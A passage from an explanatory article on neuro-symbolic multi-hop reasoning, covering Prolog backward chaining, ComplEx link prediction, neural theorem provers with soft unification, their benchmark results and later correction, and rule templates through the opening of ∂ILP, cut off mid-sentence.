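# Neuro-symbolic approaches to interpretable multi-hop reasoning: promise and scaling limits

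## What is multi-hop reasoning, and why combine neural networks with rules?

Multi-hop reasoning means reaching an answer by chaining two or more known facts. Abe is Homer's father and Homer is Bart's parent, so a person can work out that Abe is Bart's grandfather without having read it. Computer programs have drawn such conclusions since the 1970s by applying written logical rules to stored facts. Neural networks, which learn from examples and represent things as lists of numbers, are good at recognizing that two differently named things are alike. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with logical rules. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) extends the label to language models that call software tools and to game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. An older, narrower branch works on knowledge bases, and combines the two so that an answer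 needing several steps comes with a proof that a person can read.

A knowledge base is a store of facts such as fatherOf(Abe, Homer). The relation in front, fatherOf, is the predicate. Abe and Homer are constants, meaning names for particular things. If every fact links exactly two things, the store is also a knowledge graph, since one can draw it as dots joined by labelled arrows. Real knowledge bases have large holes. Rocktäschel (2017), in *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing*, cites a count in which Freebase, a large collaborative knowledge base, had no place of birth for 71% of its people. Some missing facts follow from the facts already there, given a rule:

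`grandfatherOf(X, Y) :- fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y)`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The part before `:-` is the rule's conclusion, called the head, and the part after it contains the conditions, called the body. X, Y and Z are variables that can stand for any constant, so this one rule covers every family. Applying the rule takes two facts, and each fact is a hop.

### Backward chaining

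Prolog, a logic programming language, answers questions by backward chaining. It starts from the goal, finds rules whose conclusions match it, and then tries to prove those rules' conditions. Here is a small knowledge base, adapted from Rocktäschel's.

1. `fatherOf(Abe, Homer)`
2. `parentOf(Homer, Lisa)`
3. `parentOf(Homer, Bart)`
4. `grandfatherOf(Abe, Maggie)`
5. `grandfatherOf(X, Y) :- fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y)`

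The question is who Bart's grandfather is, or `grandfatherOf(Q, Bart)` with Q unknown.

Prolog first compares the goal with every fact and every rule head, symbol by symbol, which is called unification. Two identical symbols match, a variable matches anything and takes on its value, and any other pair fails. Lines 1 to 3 fail because they have the wrong predicate. Line 4 has the right predicate but fails because Maggie and Bart are different symbols. The head of line 5 matches, with Q replacing X and Bart replacing Y, so Prolog replaces the goal with two subgoals, `fatherOf(Q, Z)` and `parentOf(Z, Bart)`. Line 1 satisfies `fatherOf(Q, Z)` and sets Q to Abe and Z to Homer. The remaining subgoal is now `parentOf(Homer, Bart)`, which is line 3, so the proof is complete and the answer is Abe.

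*End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) describes the procedure as two functions that call each other. OR tries to match the goal against everything in the knowledge base and needs only one success. AND requires every condition in a rule's body to hold, and passes each one to OR as a new goal. Proving a condition may therefore require another rule. If the knowledge base also contained `grandparentOf(X, Y) :- grandfatherOf(X, Y)`, a question about Bart's grandparent would use that rule first and then line 5. A limit on this nesting, called the proof depth, stops the search from running forever. Most branches end much sooner, at the first pair of symbols that differ.

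The record of the search (line 5, then line 1, then line 3) is the proof of the answer. Anyone can check each line and delete a bad rule if they find one.

A query for `grandpaOf(Q, Bart)` fails immediately because no fact or rule head contains the predicate `grandpaOf`, and Prolog treats "grandpa" and "grandfather" as unrelated symbols. Somebody could add a rule joining the two words, but every other pair of near-synonyms would need its own rule, and Rocktäschel points out that the problem grows once predicates include phrases taken from text.

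Inductive logic programming learns rules from examples. Given true and false statements, it looks for rules that imply the true ones but not the false ones. FOIL, a well-known system of this type from 1990, builds one rule at a time, choosing a body that covers as many true statements and as few false ones as it can. The resulting rules are readable, but the search runs over combinations of exact symbols, so the grandpa problem remains.

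### Link prediction with embeddings

Link prediction ranks the facts missing from a knowledge base by how likely they are to be true. The common method learns a vector, called an embedding, for every predicate and constant, and scores a candidate fact using the vectors of its predicate and constants. Training raises the scores of known facts and lowers those of made-up ones. If grandpaOf and grandfatherOf hold for many of the same pairs of people, their vectors end up close together without anyone having to write a rule that equates them.

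ComplEx, which Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, introduced, is the standard example. Its score for a fact with predicate *r*, first constant *s* and second constant *o* is

score(*r*, *s*, *o*) = σ( Re( Σₖ *r*ₖ · *s*ₖ · *ō*ₖ ) )

The vectors contain complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The formula multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Re keeps the real part of the sum, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The bar over *o* flips the sign of the imaginary part of each entry. Without it, swapping *s* and *o* would not change the score, so "Abe is Homer's father" and "Homer is Abe's father" would always score the same. If each vector has a single entry, with Abe as 1, Homer as *i*, and fatherOf as *i*, then fatherOf(Abe, Homer) gives *i* · 1 · (−*i*) = 1 before σ is applied,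 while fatherOf(Homer, Abe) gives *i* · *i* · 1 = −1. The score is also quick to compute, because the number of operations grows only in proportion to the length of the vectors.

The weakness is that the same formula computes the score of grandfatherOf(Abe, Bart) from only the vectors for grandfatherOf, Abe and Bart, without using the one for Homer. This is what Rocktäschel and Riedel mean when they write that such models "only learn to score facts locally". What the model has learned about Homer can affect the score only indirectly, through how training shaped the vectors for Abe and Bart.

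Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues (2017), in *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning*, tested how well embedding models infer family relations, using five artificial families and seventeen kinship relations. Four of the relations (mother, father, son and daughter) are enough to deduce the other thirteen. When the models trained on a random 80% of the facts, ComplEx and RESCAL, an older model that gives each relation a matrix of numbers, predicted the rest almost perfectly, so embeddings can pick up family patterns. The researchers then supplied everything about four families but only the four basic relations for the fifth, and tested the models on the fifth family's other thirteen. Every model failed, whereas a logic engine with the right rules would have made no mistakes.

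Their explanation is that people in separate families never occur in a fact together. The families share only the relation embeddings during training, so nothing pushes the vectors of the fifth family to resemble those of the first four. The comparison slightly favors the imagined logic engine, which is given its rules and works with noise-free data. RESCAL reached an average precision of 0.9 or better (1 is perfect) once training included a tenth of the fifth family's missing relations, though a person who understood "grandfather" would not have needed those extra facts.

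Real data are less tidy, and neural methods can have the advantage over rules there. Someone born in Athens, which is in Greece, is usually but not always Greek. A score between 0 and 1 can express this, but a plain Prolog rule cannot. The trade-off remains, and *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025) describes rule-based methods as hard to scale and embeddings as hard to explain.

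### The three promises

Rocktäschel and Riedel proposed keeping Prolog's search but changing how it compares symbols. In their neural theorem prover, two predicates or two constants match to the degree that their embeddings are similar (soft unification), so the prover can use a rule about grandfathers to answer a question about grandpas. They wanted to keep three advantages they list for symbolic provers: "multi-hop reasoning, interpretability, easy integration of domain knowledge".

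Multi-hop reasoning here meant proofs that chain several facts, as in the Abe and Bart example. Interpretability meant that the system would learn rules as vectors, which a user could then translate back into rules with ordinary predicates. Easy integration meant that an expert could type in a rule and the prover would use it like any other. The same rule would also apply to questions that used similar but not identical terms. Rocktäschel also had a legal motive for promising interpretability, because he read the European Union's data protection regulation, then about to take effect, as giving people a right to an explanation of decisions that algorithms make about them.

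Prolog already offered all three. The new claim, which experiments would have to test, was that they would remain when vectors replaced symbols. This claim also distinguished the neural theorem prover from neural networks that already did a kind of multi-hop reasoning by packing a whole chain of steps into one vector. Rocktäschel and Riedel acknowledged that those networks behaved much like simple provers, but found them neither interpretable nor easy to supply with rules.

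The idea of combining logic with neural networks was by then decades old. KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik described in 1994, used a set of rules to structure a neural network and then corrected the network through training. But its rules were propositional, meaning they had no variables, so a rule about Abe could not be applied to anyone else. Inductive logic programming, which developed in the same years, learned rules with variables but did not use vectors. Cohen's TensorLog (2016) ran rules with variables as operations trainable by gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, but it did not learn embeddings for the symbols. Within a year, Yang, Yang and Cohen had built a rule learner on TensorLog, and Rocktäschel and Riedel conceded that this system scaled better than their own.

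### Four small benchmarks and how to score them

Much of the early evidence comes from four small collections of facts. One of them, Countries, was made for testing reasoning. *On Approximate Reasoning Capabilities of Low-Rank Vector Spaces* (Bouchard, Singh and Trouillon) introduced the data, and *Holographic Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Rosasco and Poggio, 2015) turned them into three tasks of increasing difficulty. Countries covers 244 countries, 23 subregions such as Western Europe, and 5 regions such as Europe, with only two predicates, locatedIn and neighborOf. The test set contains 20 countries, each with at least one neighbour among the training countries, and every task is to predict which region a test country lies in. The tasks differ in which facts the experimenter deletes.

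- **S1** deletes the region of each test country but leaves its subregion. Two hops suffice: `locatedIn(X, Y) :- locatedIn(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)`.
- **S2** deletes the subregion as well, so the answer has to come from a neighbour: `locatedIn(X, Y) :- neighborOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)`. This rule is sometimes wrong. Egypt borders Israel, and they are on different continents.
- **S3** also deletes the region of every training country that borders a test or development country. Now three hops are necessary, for instance `locatedIn(X, Y) :- neighborOf(X, Z), neighborOf(Z, W), locatedIn(W, Y)`. Nickel and colleagues give another route, through the neighbour's subregion.

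The other three collections come from Kok and Domingos's *Statistical Predicate Invention* (2007). The sizes below are those that Rocktäschel and Riedel report.

| Benchmark | Content | Constants | Predicates | True facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Geography | 272 | 2 | 1,158 |
| Kinship | Kin terms in an Aboriginal Australian community | 104 | 26 | 10,686 |
| Nations | Relations between countries | 14 | 56 | 2,565 |
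| UMLS | Medical concepts | 135 | 49 | 6,529 |

Nations also has 111 predicates that describe a single country, which Rocktäschel and Riedel dropped because ComplEx cannot handle them. The Kinship data come from fieldwork in central Australia. According to *GLIDR* (2025), the anthropologist Denham photographed 104 speakers of Alyawarra and asked each for the kin term that applied to every other person in the pictures. The terms are anonymous in the version that Rocktäschel and Riedel used, so a reader can follow a learned rule such as `term15(X, Y) :- term5(Y, X)` but cannot tell whether it makes sense.

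All four are tiny compared with production knowledge graphs, which can hold billions of facts, but they are still used in research. For example, *ANDRE* (2026), a rule learner, recovered the S2 rule from Countries.

For Kinship, Nations and UMLS, the experimenter takes a true test fact, replaces one of its constants with each alternative in turn, discards any replacements that are also true, and has the model rank the original fact among the rest. Suppose the correct fact ranks 1st, 2nd and 10th in three such questions. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/10, or about 0.53. Hits@k is the share of questions in which the correct fact is among the first k, so here Hits@1 is 1/3, Hits@3 is 2/3 and Hits@10 is 1. Hits@10 is less informative on Nations because the dataset has only 14 constants. Each ranking therefore has at most 14 candidates, and a random ranking would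 put the correct one in the top ten at least 71% of the time.

The Countries benchmark uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is computed from a list of all candidate facts sorted from best score to worst. At each point in the list, precision is the share of facts so far that are true, and recall is the share of all true facts found so far. If the list runs true, false, true, false, precision is 1 at the first true fact and 2/3 at the second. Each true fact adds half of the recall, so the area is the average of the two precisions, about 0.83. A list with both true facts on top would score 1.

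In Rocktäschel and Riedel's experiments, ComplEx scored 99.4 out of 100 on this measure for S1, 88.0 for S2 and 48.4 for S3. Nickel and colleagues put random guessing at 32.3. The drop fits the argument about local scoring, but not every embedding model drops as far. Nickel and colleagues' model reached 69.7 on S3, and *RotatE* (2019) later reported better results on Countries than all earlier models, with a significant lead on S3. RotatE treats each predicate as a rotation, and one rotation followed by another is also a rotation, so the vectors can represent a short chain. For a test country, it outputs a score for each region but no proof.

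## How does a neural theorem prover work?

A neural theorem prover (NTP) uses Prolog's backward chaining, except that it matches symbols by how similar their embeddings are. Rocktäschel and Riedel keep Prolog's OR and AND functions and put this comparison in a third function, unify. Each complete proof gets a score between 0 and 1, and the prover returns the highest score as its answer to the query.

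### Soft unification

Unify compares two statements position by position, for instance the goal `grandpaOf(Abe, Bart)` and the rule head `grandfatherOf(X, Y)`. To compare two predicates or two constants, *a* and *b*, it computes

similarity(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*)‖)

where *v*(*a*) is the embedding of *a* and the double bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two vectors. The general formula divides this distance by 2μ², but Rocktäschel and Riedel set μ to 1/√2, which makes the divisor 1. A symbol is at distance 0 from itself, so identical symbols have similarity 1. A distance of 0.1 gives about 0.9, a distance of 0.7 about 0.5, and a distance of 2.3 about 0.1.

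The similarity between two different symbols can be small but never reaches 0, so a mismatch does not end a branch the way it does in Prolog. The NTP drops a branch only if the two statements have different numbers of arguments, if the proof would use the same rule twice, or if it has reached the maximum depth. Otherwise it continues, so even a branch that matches "grandfather" with "neighbour" survives with a low score.

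Variables work as they do in Prolog, and matching one does not lower the proof's score. Once unify has recorded a substitution such as X = Abe, X refers only to Abe, not to a blend of Abe and similar people, so a person can still read the finished proof as a chain of statements about particular things.

Unify also takes the score of the proof so far and returns the smallest of that score and the new similarities. A partial proof with a score of 0.7 can therefore never finish above 0.7. Multiplying the similarities instead would also require every step to succeed, but Rocktäschel expected this to make training unstable on longer proofs.

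### OR, AND and the depth limit

OR and AND have the same roles as in Prolog, except that OR uses unify to compare symbols. OR treats a fact as a rule without conditions, so matching a fact completes that part of the proof. Because nearly every match succeeds to some degree, OR returns many results for each condition of a rule, and AND processes the next condition once for each result.

Each call from AND to OR uses one level of proof depth, and in Rocktäschel and Riedel's pseudocode even a match with a fact needs a level. They set the maximum depth to 2 in their experiments. Read literally, the pseudocode then allows a proof to use only one rule, whose conditions must match facts directly. Using one rule to establish a condition of another would need depth 3. All the multi-hop reasoning in those experiments therefore had to fit into the body of a single rule, whereas Prolog can chain rules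 together.

### A worked example

Take the Simpson family again. Abe is Homer's father (line 1), Homer is a parent of Lisa (line 2) and of Bart (line 3), Abe is Maggie's grandfather (line 4), and line 5 is the rule `grandfatherOf(X, Y) :- fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y)`. The query is `grandpaOf(Abe, Bart)`, on which Prolog fails. Suppose that grandpaOf occurs elsewhere in the data and so has an embedding, and that its similarity to grandfatherOf is 0.9. Suppose also that no two different people are more similar than 0.3, which is the figure for Bart and Maggie. The intended proof goes like this:

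| Goal | Matched with | Similarities | Substitutions | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `grandpaOf(Abe, Bart)` | head of line 5 | 0.9 for the predicates | X = Abe, Y = Bart | 0.9 |
| `fatherOf(Abe, Z)` | line 1 | 1 for the predicates, 1 for Abe | Z = Homer | 0.9 |
| `parentOf(Homer, Bart)` | line 3 | 1 throughout | none | 0.9 |

The prover also matches the query directly with line 4, `grandfatherOf(Abe, Maggie)`. The predicates have similarity 0.9 and Abe matches himself, but Bart and Maggie have similarity 0.3, so this proof scores 0.3.

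There are twenty complete proofs. Four match the query with a fact, and sixteen use the rule, since each of its two conditions can match any of the four facts. Every proof except the intended one treats two different people as the same person at some point, so none of the others can score above 0.3. The prover takes the minimum score within each proof, then the maximum across proofs, which is 0.9. Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* that if the knowledge base contained no rules, this maximum would belong to the fact closest to the query.

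Similarity between people can make the rule unnecessary. Bart and Maggie are siblings who share most of their relatives, so training might well give them a similarity of 0.95. The direct match with line 4 would then also score 0.9, and the prover could reach the right answer by treating Bart as Maggie, without any multi-hop reasoning.

### Training

The embeddings, including those inside learned rules, start as random numbers and are the only numbers that training adjusts. The NTP is a network in the sense that its distances, minimums and maximums form one long calculation, so gradient descent can calculate how a small change in any embedding would change the final score. It has no layers of weights like those of an ordinary neural network.

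Training uses each fact in the knowledge base as a query with a target score of 1. A stored fact matches itself perfectly, so the score would be 1 from the start and the prover would learn nothing. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore set the score for matching the queried fact with itself to 0, so the prover has to find a proof from other facts and rules.

The prover must also train on false statements, or it could score well by making all the embeddings identical. Knowledge bases do not list false statements, so Rocktäschel and Riedel create them by replacing one or both constants of a known fact with random ones and discarding any result that is itself a known fact. They generate new corrupted facts in every round, and each batch of 50 training examples contains 10 known facts and 40 corrupted ones. Because knowledge bases are incomplete, a corrupted fact will sometimes be true, and the prover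 will then learn from a wrong label.

The target score is 1 for a known fact and 0 for a corrupted one. If the prover's score is *p*, the usual log loss is −log *p* for a known fact and −log(1 − *p*) for a corrupted one. The loss is small when the score is near its target and grows without limit as the score approaches the opposite value.

Suppose the prover has hidden the known fact `grandpaOf(Abe, Bart)`. The best proof of this fact scores 0.9, and its weakest match is between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf. The loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. This is also the distance between the two embeddings, because the logarithm undoes the exponential in the similarity formula. A small step can reduce the loss only by moving those two embeddings closer together. Slightly changing the embedding of Abe, Homer, Bart, fatherOf or parentOf would not change the proof's minimum match score, so their gradients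 are zero. The other nineteen proofs do not affect the maximum proof score, so they get no gradient either.

If `grandpaOf(Abe, Bart)` were instead a corrupted fact, the same two vectors would move apart. The loss would be −log 0.1, or about 2.3, and its gradient with respect to the distance would be nine times as large as for the known fact, so a confident wrong answer changes the embeddings much more than a confident right one. Rocktäschel and Riedel cap every gradient value at 1, which limits such jumps.

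Training through only the highest-scoring proof works poorly at first, because that proof is often a bad one. Suppose the random starting vectors give grandpaOf and grandfatherOf a similarity of 0.1, grandpaOf and fatherOf 0.5, and Bart and Homer 0.25. The intended proof scores 0.1. The direct match between the query and line 1, `fatherOf(Abe, Homer)`, scores 0.25 and may well win. If it does, gradient descent moves the vectors for Bart and Homer closer together, because they are the weakest match in that proof, and leaves the vectors for grandpaOf and grandfatherOf unchanged. Other examples may correct this later, but Rocktäschel and Riedel acknowledge that an NTP can take a long time to place similar symbols together and to make good use of rules.

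Rocktäschel and Riedel's remedy, which they call NTP-lambda, is to train ComplEx alongside the NTP on the same embeddings. The total loss is the NTP's log loss plus ComplEx's log loss on the same known and corrupted facts. ComplEx scores a fact from the vectors for its predicate and two constants, so its loss gives all three vectors a useful gradient in every example, whichever proof the NTP currently scores highest. After training, only the NTP makes predictions.

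This makes it harder to tell what the prover itself has learned. In the published peer reviews from NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked how much effect the NTP's own learning had in the combined model. The experiments compare ComplEx alone, the NTP alone and the two trained together. They don't include an NTP that takes its embeddings from an already trained ComplEx model and learns only the rules, which would have answered the reviewer's question more directly.

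### Turning vectors back into rules

The grandfather rule was given, but an NTP can also learn rules if someone fixes their shape in advance with a template such as `#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y)`. Each numbered slot holds a random initial vector in place of a predicate. During proofs, unify compares this vector with the embeddings of real predicates. Training adjusts the slot vectors together with the model's other parameters. If the rule helps to prove known facts without also proving corrupted ones, the vectors move towards predicates that make the rule useful. The NTP therefore finds rules by gradient descent, whereas FOIL had to search through combinations of symbols.

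To make a learned rule readable, Rocktäschel and Riedel replace each slot's vector with the known predicate whose embedding is most similar to it. They use the lowest of these similarities as the rule's confidence. Suppose slot 1 is closest to locatedIn with similarity 0.95, slot 2 to neighborOf with 0.63, and slot 3 to locatedIn with 0.80. The decoded rule is `locatedIn(X, Y) :- neighborOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)`, with confidence 0.63.

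A rule's confidence measures how closely its printed predicates resemble the vectors that the prover actually uses. The name is misleading, because confidence doesn't directly measure how often the rule is right. The rule about neighbouring countries could have a confidence of 0.99 and still put Egypt in the wrong region. No proof that uses the rule can score higher than the rule's confidence, because every slot has to match some real predicate in the proof and cannot match any of them better than the closest one.

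On Countries, NTP-lambda recovered the rule needed for each of the three tasks:

| Task | Decoded rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | `locatedIn(X, Y) :- locatedIn(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)` | 0.90 |
| S2 | `locatedIn(X, Y) :- neighborOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)` | 0.63 |
| S3 | `locatedIn(X, Y) :- neighborOf(X, Z), neighborOf(Z, W), locatedIn(W, Y)` | 0.32 |

The templates for each task included one of the right shape, so the prover had to find the predicates but not the number of hops. This is a small search because there are only two predicates. A confidence of 0.32 means that a proof using the S3 rule can never score more than 0.32, even when its conclusion is certainly true. This cap does no harm on the benchmark because AUC-PR depends only on the order of the candidates, and a true region with a score of 0.3 still comes first if the other four score 0.2. The cap would matter if the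 score were read as a probability.

On UMLS, the medical benchmark, NTP-lambda learned that several relations are transitive. It learned this for "is a" with confidence 0.77, meaning that if A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C, then A is a kind of C. It also learned it for "interacts with", which is less obviously transitive, with confidence 0.88. On the Nations benchmark, it learned with confidence 0.46 that a country expels the diplomats of countries towards which it behaves negatively. A specialist could check and debate these rules, and ComplEx produces nothing comparable.

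### The 2017 results

Rocktäschel and Riedel compared the plain NTP and NTP-lambda with ComplEx on all four benchmarks. The Countries figures are averages over ten runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Benchmark | Measure | ComplEx | NTP | NTP-lambda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries S1 | AUC-PR | 99.4 ± 0.4 | 90.8 ± 15.4 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Countries S2 | AUC-PR | 88.0 ± 2.8 | 87.4 ± 11.7 | 93.0 ± 0.4 |
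| Countries S3 | AUC-PR | 48.4 ± 6.3 | 56.7 ± 17.6 | 77.3 ± 17.0 |
| Kinship | MRR / Hits@1 / Hits@3 | 0.81 / 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.48 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.76 / 0.82 |
| Nations | MRR / Hits@1 / Hits@3 | 0.75 / 0.62 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.59 / 0.89 |
| UMLS | MRR / Hits@1 / Hits@3 | 0.89 / 0.82 / 0.96 | 0.88 / 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.87 / 0.98 |

Rocktäschel and Riedel acknowledge that the plain NTP did not do especially well. On Countries S1, which one transitive rule can solve, it averaged 90.8 and varied widely between runs. On S3 it beat ComplEx by about 8 points, which is small compared with a standard deviation of 17.6. A t-test on the published averages gives a *t* of about 1.4, well short of significance. Rocktäschel and Riedel took the weak results as a sign that good embeddings are hard to learn from unification alone.

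NTP-lambda did better, beating ComplEx on all three Countries tasks (t-test, p < 0.0001 for each). The gap is largest on S3, the task that needs the most hops, as expected if the prover chains facts. Its standard deviation of 17.0 on S3 shows that some runs still went badly.

Rocktäschel and Riedel summarised these results as their model outperforming ComplEx on three of the four knowledge bases, but they did not name the three, and the count depends on the measure. On MRR, NTP-lambda beat ComplEx on UMLS and was 0.01 behind on both Kinship and Nations. With its win on Countries, that makes two of four. It wins on a third only if a different measure is used, such as Hits@3 on Nations or Hits@1 on Kinship.

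The NIPS reviewers had reservations despite these figures. One objected that the paper compared the NTP only with ComplEx, and that it never showed the system proving a mathematical theorem despite having "proving" in its title. (The NTP proves statements from stored facts and rules, and cannot handle the functions that most mathematics needs.) Another thought the improvement over ComplEx was small for so much added complexity, and wanted the learned rules compared with those of older methods such as FOIL. Both still leaned towards accepting the paper.

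### The correction

Two years later, most of the comparison lost its footing. Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language*, presented a faster version of the NTP, and Rocktäschel and Riedel were among the co-authors. A footnote to the results discloses that the 2017 figures came from "an incorrect evaluation function, causing artificially better results". The team recalculated the figures for the plain NTP:

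| Benchmark | MRR, 2017 → corrected | Hits@1, 2017 → corrected | Hits@10, 2017 → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.60 → 0.35 | 0.48 → 0.24 | 0.78 → 0.57 |
| Nations | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.62 → 0.45 | 0.99 → 0.87 |
| UMLS | 0.88 → 0.80 | 0.82 → 0.70 | 0.97 → 0.95 |

On Kinship, the share of questions for which the correct fact ranked first fell by half. The Countries figures, which use a different measure, did not change. The footnote does not describe the fault.

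The team also did not publish corrected figures on Kinship, Nations and UMLS for ComplEx or for NTP-lambda, the variant on which the claim against ComplEx mainly rested. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) tested another successor on the same data and again left out both models. NTP-lambda's results on these benchmarks therefore appear never to have been corrected in print.

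Whether NTP-lambda still leads ComplEx depends partly on whether the faulty evaluation also inflated ComplEx's scores. The published evidence is mixed. *Neural Theorem Provers* (2017), a short workshop abstract by Rocktäschel and Riedel, reports far lower figures for every model than the full paper does. Hits@1 on UMLS was 0.47 for ComplEx and 0.51 for NTP-lambda in the abstract, compared with 0.82 and 0.87 in the full paper. Rocktäschel and Riedel did not explain the difference. Since it affects both ComplEx and the provers, a change in the shared evaluation is a plausible cause. If so, the ranking of the models might be right even though the scores are not. In the abstract, NTP-lambda also led ComplEx on Hits@1 for Kinship, at 0.39 to 0.34, but was 0.01 behind on Nations.

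*Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence that ComplEx's high figures were about right. Das and colleagues reran the existing models on Kinship and UMLS for comparison with their own system, ranking only candidates for the second constant of each fact. For ComplEx they used code released with a different paper, also co-authored by Riedel, and got an MRR of 0.84 on Kinship and 0.89 on UMLS, close to the 0.81 and 0.89 that Rocktäschel and Riedel had reported. For the provers they used Rocktäschel and Riedel's released code. The plain NTP reached 0.61 and 0.87, which is near the uncorrected figures and far from the corrected 0.35 on Kinship. The released code most likely contained the same fault, so these NTP results cannot be used as corrected figures.

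If ComplEx's figures are roughly right, the plain NTP no longer ties with it on Nations, since the NTP's corrected MRR is 0.61 against ComplEx's 0.75. NTP-lambda's lead on UMLS is also in doubt, because it was 0.04 in MRR and the correction lowered the plain NTP's score there by twice that. Of the three wins claimed on four benchmarks, only the one on Countries is secure.

Even there, NTP-lambda beats ComplEx but not embedding models in general. Das and colleagues also tested ConvE, which combines embeddings with a small convolutional network and uses no rules. It scored 99.0 on S2 and 86.0 on S3, compared with 93.0 and 77.3 for NTP-lambda. On Kinship and UMLS, they tested DistMult, which is essentially ComplEx without the imaginary numbers. It reached an MRR of 0.88 on Kinship and 0.94 on UMLS, while NTP-lambda reached 0.79 and 0.91 in the run that probably overstated its performance. By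 the end of 2017, the case for the NTP already rested more on its readable rules than on its accuracy.

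## Who decides what shape the rules may take?

Someone has to write the templates from which an NTP learns its rules. Rocktäschel and Riedel used these:

| Benchmark | Templates | Copies of each |
|---|---|---|
| Countries S1 | `#1(X, Y) :- #1(Y, X)` and `#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #2(Z, Y)` | 3 |
| Countries S2 | the S1 templates, plus `#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y)` | 3 |
| Countries S3 | the S2 templates, plus `#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, W), #4(W, Y)` | 3 |
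| Kinship, Nations, UMLS | `#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Y)`, `#1(X, Y) :- #2(Y, X)` and `#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y)` | 20 |

A slot number that occurs twice in a template stands for the same predicate both times. Copies of a template start from different random vectors, so they can become different rules.

Each Countries task has its own list of templates, and only S3's list includes the three-hop template that its solution needs. With only two predicates, the S1 templates allow just six different rules, and the S3 templates allow 26. Rocktäschel and Riedel also knew the solutions, since their paper gives the rule for each task. When they write that the NTP "recovered" these rules, they mean that it picked the right predicates from these few options. The paper reports no run in which all three tasks share one list, so it is unclear whether the extra templates would have hurt performance on the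 easier tasks.

The NTP's result on UMLS is more impressive, because the two-condition template allows over a hundred thousand rules there and the prover was not given the rule that "interacts with" is transitive. But it could not have found a rule with three conditions, however useful, because no template allowed one. With only 20 copies of the two-condition template, at most 20 of the 49 predicates could get a two-condition rule of their own, although soft unification can apply one rule to several similar predicates.

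The order of the variables excludes more rules than one might expect. Two people are siblings if someone is a parent of both:

`siblingOf(X, Y) :- parentOf(Z, X), parentOf(Z, Y)`

This rule doesn't fit the two-condition template, which requires X to come first in the first condition. The NTP could learn it only if the knowledge base also had a predicate such as childOf. Rocktäschel and Riedel do say that they learn rules of "predefined structure", so it is fair to read them as claiming that the NTP learns which predicates belong together. Conditional theorem provers, a 2020 successor, generate rules to suit each goal but also keep the variable positions fixed.

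### How many rules fit one template

Supplying more and longer templates is difficult because each template can produce so many candidate rules. For example, a template with two conditions has three slots, including the conclusion, and any predicate can go in each. FB15k-237, a widely used extract from Freebase, has 237 predicates, so this template alone allows 237³, or about 13.3 million, candidate rules.

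| Predicates | Rules with two conditions | Rules with three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Countries) | 2³ = 8 | 2⁴ = 16 |
| 49 (UMLS) | 49³ = 117,649 | 49⁴ = 5,764,801 |
| 237 (FB15k-237) | 237³ ≈ 13.3 million | 237⁴ ≈ 3.2 billion |

An NTP uses gradient descent instead of trying these rules one by one, but the more rules a template covers, the more bad ones training can settle on. Longer rules also need more templates. Each condition can run in either direction, so covering all chains of up to three conditions takes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 templates, and the prover has to build proofs for every copy of each. Keeping the list of templates short makes training easier, but the NTP can then find only the kinds of rules that the person who wrote the list expected.

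### Differentiable inductive logic programming

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) uses a template that contains less information. In its system, differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP), the template specifies how many extra variables a rule may have, but not where they go. ∂ILP generates every rule that fits the template and learns a weight for each pair of rules.

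∂ILP also reasons in the opposite direction from an NTP. It starts from the stored facts, applies the rules, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats, a method called forward chaining. In family terms, Evans and Grefenstette's worked example has four people in a line, each a parent of the next, and the task is to learn ancestorOf. The user supplies two rule templates:

- The first allows no extra variables and only the known predicate, parentOf. Eight rules fit it, including `ancestorOf(X, Y) :- parentOf(X, Y), parentOf(X, Y)`. The repetition is harmless, and it is there because every rule in ∂ILP must have exactly two conditions.
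- The second allows one extra variable and requires a learned predicate in the body. Fifty-eight rules fit it, including `ancestorOf(X, Y) :- parentOf(X, Z), ancestorOf(Z, Y)`.

That makes 8 × 58 = 464 possible pairs. In each round of forward chaining, ∂ILP applies all 464 and takes a weighted average of their conclusions. Training shifts the weight towards pairs that produce the right ancestors, and the two rules printed above solve the task. The second rule is recursive, using ancestorOf to establish ancestorOf, so the same two rules cover any number of generations, given enough rounds. An NTP cannot do this because it is not allowed to use the same rule twice in a proof.

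Some restrictions come with the system. Each learned predicate has exactly two rules, predicates take at most two arguments, and rules cannot contain constants or the word "not". Evans and Grefenstette point out that the limit of two conditions costs nothing in principle, because an invented predicate can split a longer rule. The three-hop rule for Countries would become

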